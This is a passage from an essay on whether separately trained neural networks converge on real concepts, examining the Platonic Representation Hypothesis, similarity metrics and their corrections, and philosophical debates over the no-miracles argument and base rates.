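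Here too, the experimenters supplied a constraint by requiring the stored variables to change in a very simple way over time. Mars sometimes appears to reverse direction when seen from Earth, but both planets' angles around the Sun increase steadily if their orbits are circular. Any weighted sum of these angles also changes steadily, so the network could store mixtures instead of one angle per variable. The constraint may not be essential, since *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) also obtained mixtures with a method that learned how the variables change over time.

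*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding variables in videos of moving objects, including double pendulums. The method first estimated how many variables a system needs, then trained a network to predict later frames using that many variables. It found four for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. Four matches the two angles and two speeds a physicist would use for the rigid pendulum. The learned variables need not be angles or speeds, since any reversible recoding of those quantities would predict equally well.

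Even the match in the number of variables is less secure than it first looked. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) re-estimated the counts with the original method and got averages of 3.52 for the rigid pendulum and 4.46 for the elastic one. The variables from the original method also jumped abruptly during a single video. A revised method that favoured continuous variables gave 4.02 and 6.00, and its variables looked more like those a physicist would use. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) likewise found a highly disorganised set of states when it trained networks without a smoothness constraint.

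*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a network trained on simulated positions and velocities, without physical labels, recovered Kepler's third law almost exactly. The network's internal frequencies varied as the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, compared with −1.5 in Kepler's law. The result shows that prediction can lead a network to a precise regularity. However, this regularity relates the size of orbits to their timing, so the result doesn't show that the network represented force.

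### Carrying a concept over to a new task

An internal variable that tracks a real property should help with other tasks that depend on that property, as well as the task it was trained on. We have no reason to expect this of a variable that tracks only what its training task requires. Success on a new task is therefore evidence that the variable tracks the property, which accuracy on the training task could not provide. Perrin's case for atoms had the same form, since a number estimated from the jittering of particles also had to fit the way particles settle. For the hospital cluster, we could test whether membership predicts how patients respond to a drug first prescribed after the network was trained.

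In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and Mukhopadhyay (2025) studied Walrus, a large network trained on simulations of many physical systems. They found directions in its internal space that corresponded to phenomena such as vortices and diffusion. Adding or subtracting a direction while the network ran could create or remove vortices, or speed up the simulated process. Directions found in one physical system also changed the behaviour of others. This positive result is early evidence, but it includes both intervention and transfer, neither of which comes from reading out the network's values.

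A new test can also keep the original task but measure something that training did not score. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, found that networks could generate paths that each looked physically plausible even though the distribution of a quantity such as energy across all the paths was wrong.

Failure to transfer is harder to interpret than success. A network may represent a property in a form that brief further training cannot use, as the Othello results suggest, or the new examples may be too few to show which property matters. The experimenters must also decide in advance which property to test for, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their probe can show that a network does not generalise by Newtonian states, but they need another hypothesis, such as the one about legal moves, to find out what it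 uses instead.

Successful transfer is also inconclusive, because a concept might carry over to every task we try and fail on the next, as grue would in 2040. It does not establish the independence claim either, since a convention such as which side of the road people drive on can help with many tasks.

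## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts?

A concept that serves one network well on several tasks could still be a quirk of that network's design or training, so researchers have compared networks trained separately, sometimes on different kinds of data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design, task or type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will recover the same underlying world. As Landau and Keren point out, the measurements compare networks' internal encodings, so a claim about reality goes a step beyond them.

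### How to score the similarity of two networks

Researchers compare tables of similarities, and not individual units, because two networks may differ in size and no unit in one need correspond to any unit in the other. Each network turns an item *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), and the similarity of two items is the inner product of their lists (the sum of the products of matching entries):

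*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩.

The table of all these similarities is the network's kernel. To compare a network trained on pictures with one trained on text, researchers give pictures to the first and the matching captions to the second. Suppose that four captioned pictures produce these similarities:

| Pair | Picture network | Text network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, tiger | 0.9 | 0.6 |
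| Cat, bus | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cat, taxi | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Tiger, bus | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tiger, taxi | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bus, taxi | 0.4 | 0.9 |

One option is to correlate the two columns, which gives about 0.44. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure, also compares the whole tables. Such measures are global, since every pair counts, and they depend on the sizes of the similarities.

Huh and colleagues relied mainly on mutual nearest neighbours, which ignores sizes. For each item *i*, we list the *k* most similar other items in each network, *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*), and average the fraction of the lists that coincides over all *n* items:

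(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*.

With *k* = 1, the cat and the tiger are each other's nearest neighbours in both networks, and the bus's nearest neighbour is the taxi. But the taxi's nearest neighbour is the tiger in the picture network, perhaps because both are orange, and the bus in the text network. The networks agree on three of the four items, so the score is 3/4. Two unrelated networks would average 1/3, because each item has three possible neighbours.

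Neither method can show that two networks have the same individual variables. Rotating a network's internal space leaves every inner product unchanged, so two networks would get a perfect score if one represented discs by size and brightness and the other by the rotated mixtures *u* and *v*. A high score shows that two networks relate things in similar ways, which they can do without sharing individual concepts.

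### The evidence for the hypothesis

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with different designs, tasks and training sets. The networks that did best on a range of other visual tasks were also the most alike. They also compared language models with vision networks on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, scoring each pair by the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two had in common. Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with the vision networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, whereas identical neighbourhoods would score 1 and unrelated networks about 0.01. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

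To explain the convergence, they cited the pressures towards simple and widely useful representations, and added that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. They also derived a result for an idealised world of separate events, in which every medium records each event without losing information. Their learner has to distinguish observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it gives to two observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

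log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))].

If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log₂ 8 = 3. This value is the same whether the learner works from pictures, sound or any other medium, because the probabilities are the same in each.

Real media lose information. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that networks trained on two different media can agree only as far as the media share information. Colour comes closer to the ideal case. They computed how similar colours are, first from how often the colours occur together in pictures and then from language models, and both results roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

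### Scores that rise by chance

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes, width and depth.

A network's width, *d*, is the number of entries in each of its lists. If the lists are long and there are few items, random lists are nearly unrelated to one another, so each item is similar only to itself. Two random networks then have almost the same table of similarities, and CKA counts this as agreement. CKA's chance level grows in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *n* is the number of items. This ratio was as high as 8 in the original comparison. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is exactly *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours counted for each item, and does not depend on the width.

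Depth affects the result because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, and two 32-layer networks give 1,024.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with a permutation test:

1. Compute the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
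2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle in every layer, and compute the best score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and find the threshold τ that chance scores exceed only 5% of the time.
4. Replace the original score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with 0 if *s* is below τ.

For example, a CKA score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

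They applied the correction to 204 pairs, each combining one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision networks. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and corrected CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after correction, so the networks agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how close they were.

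Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships. They present it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but not vice versa.

### Is the agreement only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, the measure links the most similar pair of items, then the next most similar, and so on, skipping any pair already connected through other links, until all the items are connected. The score is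 the fraction of links the two networks share.

In the example, the picture network links cat to tiger, tiger to taxi and taxi to bus. The text network links cat to tiger, cat to taxi and taxi to bus. They share two of three links and differ in the one that joins the animals to the vehicles.

On the same 204 pairs, with the same correction, every pair shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. conclude that relations converge globally as well as locally. This contradicts the claim that only local structure converges, but the new measure still depends partly on neighbourhoods. A network's set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the set, so it is unsurprising that the new scores and the neighbour scores ranked the 204 pairs in almost the same order, with a correlation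 of 0.968.

The two groups agree about distances. You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log *D*ᴬ − log *D*ᴮ| / τ),

where *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ are the rescaled distances in the two networks and τ (now a tolerance, not a threshold) sets how closely they must match. With τ = 0.01, only 5.8% of the local agreement and 5.5% of the global agreement remained. A large drop was inevitable, because at that setting a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to less than 0.0001. The better evidence is that the advantage of larger models also faded as the test became stricter.

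Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether the agreement was ever local. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 pictures, so a car's neighbours may be other vehicles only because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, the nearest match may be a car in the same pose for a vision network, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items and still used ten neighbours, the score for one pairing of a vision network with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks trained on the same medium kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, agreement between pictures and text was stable.

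This suggests that picture and text networks share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. The arrangement within categories is not just noise, since six language models given detailed captions ordered the distances within picture categories in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Longer captions brought language models closer to vision networks, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, agreement between language models and vision networks was only 51–58% of the agreement among vision networks, on a measure that ranks all the distances.

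When Koepke and colleagues measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, they also found that newer language models did not continue the original trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision network, again using 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours. The correlation between a language model's agreement with the vision network and its score on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for another set of pictures. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

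Herbst and colleagues also report scores that help interpret the original 0.16. On the Wikipedia pictures, their best picture–text score was 0.143, compared with 0.538 for two vision networks and around 0.5 for two language models. With better captions, some picture–text pairs scored above 0.3, which was higher than the score for CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. Agreement between pictures and text is therefore substantial, though much weaker than agreement within one medium. These tests also used small collections, so they do not count against the finding that agreement on close neighbours collapses in large ones.

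### Networks that predict the same environment

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained such models on five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a pile of granular material. Each model received its input from one of several existing vision networks, which were not trained further. The part that learned to predict the next state had the same design in every model. They compared this part's internal states with those of a reference model that had performed well at planning.

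Models with transformer-based vision networks generally became more like the reference over ten passes through the training data, even when their vision networks had been trained by very different methods. The vision networks alone don't explain this similarity, because the predictors were usually less alike than their inputs after one pass, then became more alike again without generally becoming more like their inputs. Li and colleagues also joined layers from several pairs of good models using a small trained adapter, with little loss in planning performance.

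A model that used ResNet, an older type of vision network, did not clearly approach the reference. Li and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, but its poor performance may be part of the reason. Its success rate was only 26% at a pushing task and 30% at a task with a wall, compared with 90% at both for the reference. The experiment shows convergence under favourable conditions, since the predictors shared a design, a goal and an environment.

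### Language models and brains

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared models with human brain activity recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. In 22 of them, researchers gave people and a model the same material, such as a story, and fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal states. Researchers usually score the formula by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

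Larger models usually predicted brain activity better. The review counts this in favour of the Platonic hypothesis, but it also describes an experiment that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size. Once the researchers controlled for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A wider network can score better because it gives the linear formula more inputs, much as width inflates CKA. A good fit also shows only that a model contains information related to brain activity, and the model and the brain may organise that information differently.

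Other results in the review suggest that brain scores don't simply follow skill at prediction. Models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, came close to the highest score, and further improvements in predicting text did not raise the score. Training models to follow instructions improved their match to brain activity by an average of 6% in a comparison of 25 models, but in another comparison the benefit was not significant after controlling for model size.

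### Shared features

Huh and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", individual units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision networks. These matches are more direct evidence of shared concepts than a similarity score, because rotating one network's internal space would destroy them.

In language models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each internal state from a few features in a large dictionary. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained sparse autoencoders on many models, including image and text models. In one test, the dictionary had 16,384 features, with 128 active for each item. Similarities between items typically agreed better across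 models when calculated from the active features than from the original states.

They explain this by supposing that each item has the same small set of attributes in every network, but that each network weights them differently. "Tiger" might activate features for animals, stripes and danger in two networks, with stripes counting for more in one. Items that share many attributes would be neighbours in both networks, but the distances between them would differ, which is the pattern Gröger and colleagues found. This supports the idea of shared features, although the comparison uses similarities between items and does not match the features one by one.

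Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single list of numbers) agreed more about common words than rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation falls with the square root of its frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the noise. Some disagreement between networks may therefore come from having too few examples.

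Some of the learners in these comparisons were much more independent than others. Internet pictures and captions, for example, both reflect people's choices about what to photograph and write about.

| Result | What converged | Between which learners | Shared training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Nearest neighbours, more so in better networks | 78 vision networks | Training sets varied |
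| Gröger and colleagues | Nearest neighbours, but not distances | 12 language models and 17 vision networks | Different media, but largely from the internet |
| You and colleagues | Links that connect the whole collection; distances only weakly | The same 204 pairs | As above |
| Koepke and colleagues | Broad categories, but not close neighbours | Language models and vision networks | Different media, but largely from the internet |
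| Koepke and colleagues | Fine ordering within categories | Six language models | Overlapping text from the internet |
| Herbst and colleagues | Nearest neighbours, more so in models with more general knowledge | 21 language models and a vision network | Different media, but largely from the internet |
| Li and colleagues | Nearest neighbours among predicted states | World models with transformer-based vision networks | Yes, the same simulated environments |
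| López-Cardona and colleagues | Information that a linear formula can relate to brain activity | Language models and people | No, but both learned from human language |
| Dravid and colleagues | Individual units that respond to the same patterns | Vision networks | Training sets varied |
| Bangachev and colleagues | Similarities calculated from sparse features | Models of pictures and text | Training sets varied, with much material from the internet |

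## Would convergence be a miracle if the concepts were not real?

Separately trained networks overlap to some extent in which things they represent as similar. The no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science suggests that this convergence could be evidence about the world. As *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* recounts, Putnam said in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. For example, quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, predicts the magnetism of the electron to better than one part in a billion. If the theory were not even roughly true, that accuracy would be an extraordinary coincidence.

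A similar argument applies to learned concepts:

1. Many separately trained networks form the same concept and predict well with it.
2. If the concept matched something in the world, we would expect this.
3. If the concept matched nothing, it would be a remarkable coincidence.
4. So the concept probably matches something.

Huh and colleagues cite convergent realism, the view that scientists come closer to the truth by observing the world, and add that "our position is that deep nets work similarly". Landau and Keren point out that Huh and colleagues' hypothesis can also be read more modestly, as the claim that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their data.

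A concept that helps many networks predict data they have not seen has captured some regularity in that data, so the pattern claim holds without the miracle argument. The argument matters for the kind and independence claims, so in this section a concept is "real" if it picks out a kind or property that does not depend on what people think, feel or do. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle the reference claim, since several such properties may occur together.

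### The argument in numbers

Let *R* be the hypothesis that a concept is real, and *C* the observation that many networks converge on it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *R* after we observe *C*:

*P*(*R* | *C*) = *P*(*C* | *R*) · *P*(*R*) / [*P*(*C* | *R*) · *P*(*R*) + *P*(*C* | not *R*) · *P*(not *R*)].

The result depends on the prior probability *P*(*R*) and on how likely convergence would be if the concepts were real and if they were not. The numbers below are invented to show how much each factor matters.

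| Case | Prior | Chance of convergence if real | Chance of convergence if not real | Probability after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Shared training data | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Independent learners, real concepts rare | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

If the networks learn independently, convergence is 18 times as likely if the concept is real than if it is not, which raises the probability that it is real from 0.2 to about 0.82. If they share training data, convergence is only about 1.3 times as likely, because the networks would probably have picked up the concept even if it were not real. The probability then rises only to about 0.25.

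### What if real concepts are rare?

In the last row, the learners are as independent as in the first, but a concept they converge on is still probably not real. If 20 of 1,000 candidate concepts are real, and networks converge on 18 of those and 49 of the other 980, then only 18 of the 67 shared concepts are real.

Colin Howson raised this objection to the no-miracles argument in 2000, and Magnus and Callender developed it in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004). They compare a theory's success to a positive result on a medical test. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Anyone who concludes from a positive test that the patient is probably ill has ignored the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

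A doctor can find out how common a disease is, but Magnus and Callender see no comparable way to find out how common true theories are. If realists could find this out, they would already have grounds for believing particular theories and would not need the no-miracles argument. They also can't just assume that true theories are common, because their opponents deny it.

Realists also cannot solve the problem by looking only at the theories that mature sciences accept. Nearly all of these theories succeed, but scientists accepted them largely because they succeed, so we cannot use their success rate to judge whether successful theories are more likely to be true. The same bias can affect research on networks if researchers report the recognisable features that recur and set aside the units that respond to an odd mixture of things.

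*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that the base-rate objection does not apply to realists, because they defend only well-established theories and not current theories in general. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022) argues that people commit the fallacy only when they have access to the base rate, and nobody does here. This may clear realists of the fallacy, but they still need a prior to reach a high probability. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, thinks the argument is unlikely to succeed in a purely probabilistic version and considers whether it works better as an inference to the best explanation. Magnus and Callender doubt that this would persuade anti-realists, who question whether such inferences are reliable.

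The most promising reply for learned concepts comes from Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, whose 2018 argument Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends. They estimate the base rate from how often theories in a field succeed. In terms of concepts, let *k* be the chance that networks converge on a concept that is not real. The overall rate of convergence can't exceed *P*(*R*) + *k*, so

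*P*(*R*) ≥ *P*(*C*) − *k*.

If networks converge on 40% of candidate concepts and *k* is 0.05, at least 35% of the candidates are real. The probability that a shared concept is real is then at least 0.92.

Magnus and Callender object that no one can count all the theories that scientists have ever considered. Features of networks are easier to count, because a researcher can list every feature in one network's dictionary and check how many recur in another. But the researcher can't work out *k* from this count. If *k* were 0.35, the same 40% would guarantee only that at least 5% of the candidates are real.

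Florian Boge also questions whether past successes are evidence about a new case. If some weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, we might not expect the same of a new forecaster merely because she also talked about the weather. Nyström replies that, without specific information about her, we should treat her as a random member of the group, and that anyone who disagrees needs to identify a relevant difference. We can often identify such a difference between learned concepts. Many vision networks have units that detect edges, and edges are an efficient way to encode almost any picture. The networks' convergence on edges is therefore little evidence about whether networks that share a concept of sarcasm have found a real kind.

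### Only the successful survive

Van Fraassen explained the success of science without appealing to truth. A Darwinian can explain why mice run from cats by pointing out that mice that failed to run did not survive, without assuming that a mouse correctly perceives the cat as an enemy. In the same way, scientists discard theories that make bad predictions, so it is no surprise that the remaining theories make good ones. This explanation fits neural networks even better, since training repeatedly strengthens the variables that reduce the loss.

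Critics reply that this explains why we have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. For example, if an orchestra hires only people who play well at an audition, this explains why all its violinists are good, but not why any one of them is. That may have more to do with twenty years of practice. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* defends van Fraassen by arguing that someone who has explained why we chose successful theories doesn't also have to explain why each one succeeds.

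Even if that defence works, selection for accurate prediction explains why each network has useful concepts, but not why different networks have the same ones. A network can draw discs equally well using size and brightness or mixtures of the two, so selection for accuracy would keep either pair. If networks nevertheless agree, something else must narrow the choice. It could be the structure of the world or something the networks have in common.

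Van Fraassen also allowed that the surviving theories had latched on to actual regularities in nature, so he in effect accepted the pattern claim. *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science* (2024) gives the world a larger role in explaining that success. It argues that anti-realists can credit the external world with the success of the remaining theories, because scientists require theories to make claims that observation could refute. Realists and selectionists can therefore agree that the world eliminates theories that predict badly. They disagree about whether the surviving theories also describe the world correctly beyond what they predict.

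### What else could make networks agree?

Networks learn largely from things people have made. If people photograph cars and write about them with the same interests in mind, a vision network and a language model will form similar concepts of cars, whether or not those concepts match a kind that exists apart from our interests. Once we know exactly what the training data contain, knowing more about the world does not help us predict what a network will learn. A network's concept is therefore evidence about the world only to the extent that its data are. Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true. Training a thousand networks on the same text to check whether the text is true is a similar mistake.

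The instruments that record the data also reflect human needs. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that ordinary photographs capture only the wavelengths people can see, about 380 to 780 nanometres. Photographers usually take them from eye level, and common file formats discard details that people rarely notice. Sound recordings are similarly suited to human ears. A species that lived deep underwater would record the same planet very differently.

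Training methods can produce agreement too. Ramidi and Scharp compare them to a program that compresses documents, pictures and spreadsheets into ZIP files, which all have the same format whatever they contain. One popular way to represent words as lists of numbers in effect compresses a table of which words occur together. A common training objective pulls matching items together and spreads the rest evenly over a sphere. Two networks with the same objective may therefore arrange their data in similar ways partly because of it. If so, changing the training procedure should reduce the agreement, and Ramidi and Scharp cite theoretical work that predicts this for some small changes.

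Some of these causes threaten realism more than others. Shared data and shared objectives can make networks agree on concepts that are not real, which raises *k*. A camera that records only visible light mostly causes a different problem, because it misses things that are there, though the light it does record is real. Ramidi and Scharp also suggest that the shared structure may depend on conditions on Earth, such as its gravity and atmosphere. A concept useful only on Earth would be local, but it could still describe something that does not depend on minds.

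### Keeping the measurements without the metaphysics

*Reality and Practice* accepts that networks are converging and that tables of similarities can be used to measure this, but denies that either supports a Platonic conclusion. The mathematics compares relations between items, and in Huh and colleagues' idealised result, the networks converge on a statistic about which events occur together. The mathematics does not require an ideal object behind that statistic.

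The paper offers an alternative based on Wittgenstein's later work. He observed that no single feature is common to all games. Board games, ball games and children's games have overlapping similarities, like members of a family, and we learn the word "game" by taking part in the practices where people use it. On this reading, learned categories are useful compressions of such similarities. Pictures and text agree because the same human practices, under the same physical constraints, connect them. Since practices change, the shared arrangement of concepts reflects the practices of one period.

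A realist can reply that the physical constraints may explain some of the agreement better than the practices do. Changing a law can change how people classify marriages, but not the boiling point of water. If networks trained on text from different centuries disagreed about marriage and agreed about boiling, the agreement about boiling would need an explanation other than changing practice. The comparison would be imperfect, because a practice can also survive for centuries, but it would separate two explanations that text from a single period can't.

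Ramidi and Scharp also accept the shared structure. They separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

1. Representations learned from different languages and media share a structure.
2. The amount of shared structure is growing.
3. The shared structure represents the world accurately.
4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

They defend the first claim, reject the fifth, and take no position on the rest. In their best example, the English word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in a network's internal space, and the Portuguese word is close to "serpente" and "monstro". Pictures of dragons have similar neighbours. So networks can converge on a concept even when nothing in the world corresponds to it.

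One explanation for the shared structure is the way people experience the world. We often encounter mountains and trails together, so we write about and photograph them together. Networks trained on the text and the photographs pick up the same pattern. This explanation also covers dragons, because a concept doesn't have to refer to anything itself as long as it belongs to a system of representations that people made in this way.

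The dragon example is good evidence that *k* is not negligible for networks trained on human text and pictures. It is weaker evidence against the pattern claim, because the networks have correctly learned how people write about and draw dragons. A realist could also restrict the argument to concepts that help predict things people did not invent, such as instrument readings.

Ramidi and Scharp argue convincingly against the fifth claim, but most realists don't need it. Ramidi and Scharp note that a bowl of room-temperature water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to a hand that has been in warm water, so "feels hot" partly describes us. But temperature is still a property of the water, even though physicists explain it by the motion of molecules and do not consider it fundamental. Their explanation of the convergence also helps realists, because it begins with things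 that really do occur together. They call the match between the networks and the world indirect and partial, and many realists would accept that.

Other critics of universal concepts point to scale. Today's networks learn mostly about dogs, chairs and other roughly human-sized things. A network trained only on simulations of quantum systems, or on the distribution of galaxies, might form concepts with no counterpart in ours. Combining all these data might not produce a single set of concepts either, because physicists use different theories at different scales and sometimes cannot derive one smoothly from another. For example, a theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness where light is focused, and physicists need ideas from both ray and wave theories to understand the bright patterns that form there.

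This is a serious objection to the prediction that all networks will end with one representation of everything, but a weaker one to realism about particular concepts. As Magnus argued about cells and molecules, kinds can be relative to a domain and still be real. A gear's speed of rotation, for example, is real even if it is useless to a network trained on galaxies.

### Does convergence support more than structure?

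John Worrall proposed structural realism in 1989 to reconcile the no-miracles argument with the fact that scientists have abandoned many successful theories. Structural realists believe what successful theories imply about the relations among things, but not what they imply about the nature of those things. For example, Augustin Fresnel found accurate equations for how much light glass reflects, while believing that light was a vibration in an invisible medium. Physicists later stopped believing in the medium but continued to use the equations.

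Magnus and Callender think the reason for this compromise disappears if the arguments on both sides ignore base rates. Research on networks gives a separate reason to consider it, because the usual measures of convergence only compare relations and can't show which of several equivalent sets of variables is the real one.

A classic objection is that even structural realism may say too little. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that we can define relations with any structure we like on any collection that has enough members. So saying only that the world contains relations with a certain structure tells us little more than how many things there are. The objection is less of a problem for comparisons of networks, because the researchers specify the items. They know that a particular picture shows a tiger, and they can ask whether tigers really resemble cats more than buses in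 ways that matter for prediction.

A category's relations to other categories can also be enough to identify it. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched categories in a vision network with words in a language model, using only the similarities within each network and no examples of correct pairs. With ten categories, their program sometimes matched all of them correctly. A classifier built this way labelled 51.1% of pictures correctly on a standard test, where guessing would have given 10%.

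This identifies categories such as "cat", but not the internal variables that a network uses to tell cats from other things. Matches between individual units, such as the Rosetta neurons, are better evidence about those variables. Similarity scores could therefore support claims about structure at most, but some other kinds of convergence could support more.

### Learners that share only the world

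For the argument to work, agreement must be unlikely if the concept is not real. Two learners provide separate evidence if, supposing that the concept is not real, one learner's having it does not make the other more likely to have it:

*P*(*C*₁ and *C*₂ | not *R*) = *P*(*C*₁ | not *R*) · *P*(*C*₂ | not *R*).

The same must hold if the concept is real. Suppose each learner has a 0.9 chance of forming the concept if it is real and a 0.3 chance if it is not. If the prior probability that the concept is real is 0.02, one learner forming it raises that probability to only 0.06. Four independent learners raise it to 0.62, and six raise it to 0.94. If all six had copied the concept from one source, the probability would still be 0.06. Enough independent learners can therefore overcome a low base rate, but adding learners that copied from the same source cannot.

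Learners with different architectures or random starting points would be independent only if they also had different objectives, and data that came from the world by different routes, preferably with little human selection. Perrin's estimates of Avogadro's number were independent in this way, because an error in measuring how particles jitter would not normally produce a matching error in measuring how they settle.

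Some existing comparisons reduce the human influence on one side but don't remove it. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Cichy and colleagues found related patterns of similarity in the brains of people and macaques that saw the same 92 pictures of objects. Macaques don't read, so human text can't explain their side of the match, although people chose the pictures and the two species have similar visual systems. Kumar and colleagues compared the chemistry of thousands of smelly substances with the words people use for their smells, such as "citrus" and "woody". A program that received only chemical attributes predicted the type of description with scores of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chemical side of this comparison doesn't come from anyone's experience, though chemists decided which attributes to record.

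Ramidi and Scharp also propose training networks on pictures, sounds and descriptions of a simulated world whose underlying factors are known. Researchers could then estimate *P*(*C* | *R*) and *k* by counting how often networks converge on those factors and how often they converge on something else. The orbit experiments of Vafa and colleagues show why this would be useful, since their network predicted the motion of simulated planets very accurately without generalising according to Newtonian force. Estimates from a simulation would apply to other data only if networks learned from both in similar ways.

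Magnus and Callender recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about all successful theories with "retail" arguments about particular things. When physicists announced the W particle, they had to estimate how often other events would look like one, which they could do because they had already tested theories of those events. Someone investigating whether a network's concept is real can likewise estimate how often the data, the objective and the architecture would produce such a concept if it were not real.

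Even fully independent learners can agree on something that depends on minds. For example, visitors from another planet who tracked British traffic by radar, with no access to human language or photographs, would soon discover that cars keep to the left, even though this is a convention.

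## Which categories predicted well and were later judged not to be real kinds?

In the late eighteenth century, many leading chemists and physicists believed that heat was a fluid. They used the idea to make accurate predictions, but there is no such fluid. The philosopher Larry Laudan used cases like this to attack the no-miracles argument's inference from a theory's success to its truth.

### Laudan's list

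Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, lists twelve theories, including the humoral theory of medicine, the phlogiston theory of combustion and two theories of the ether. He counts a theory as successful if it worked well, meaning that it explained a variety of things and led to confirmed predictions. His argument, known as the pessimistic induction, runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory is not even approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were nothing like genes, no theory of genes could be close to the truth.
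2. Many past theories were successful even though, as far as we can now tell, their central terms referred to nothing.
3. So a theory's success is not a good reason to think it approximately true, and this applies to our own theories too.

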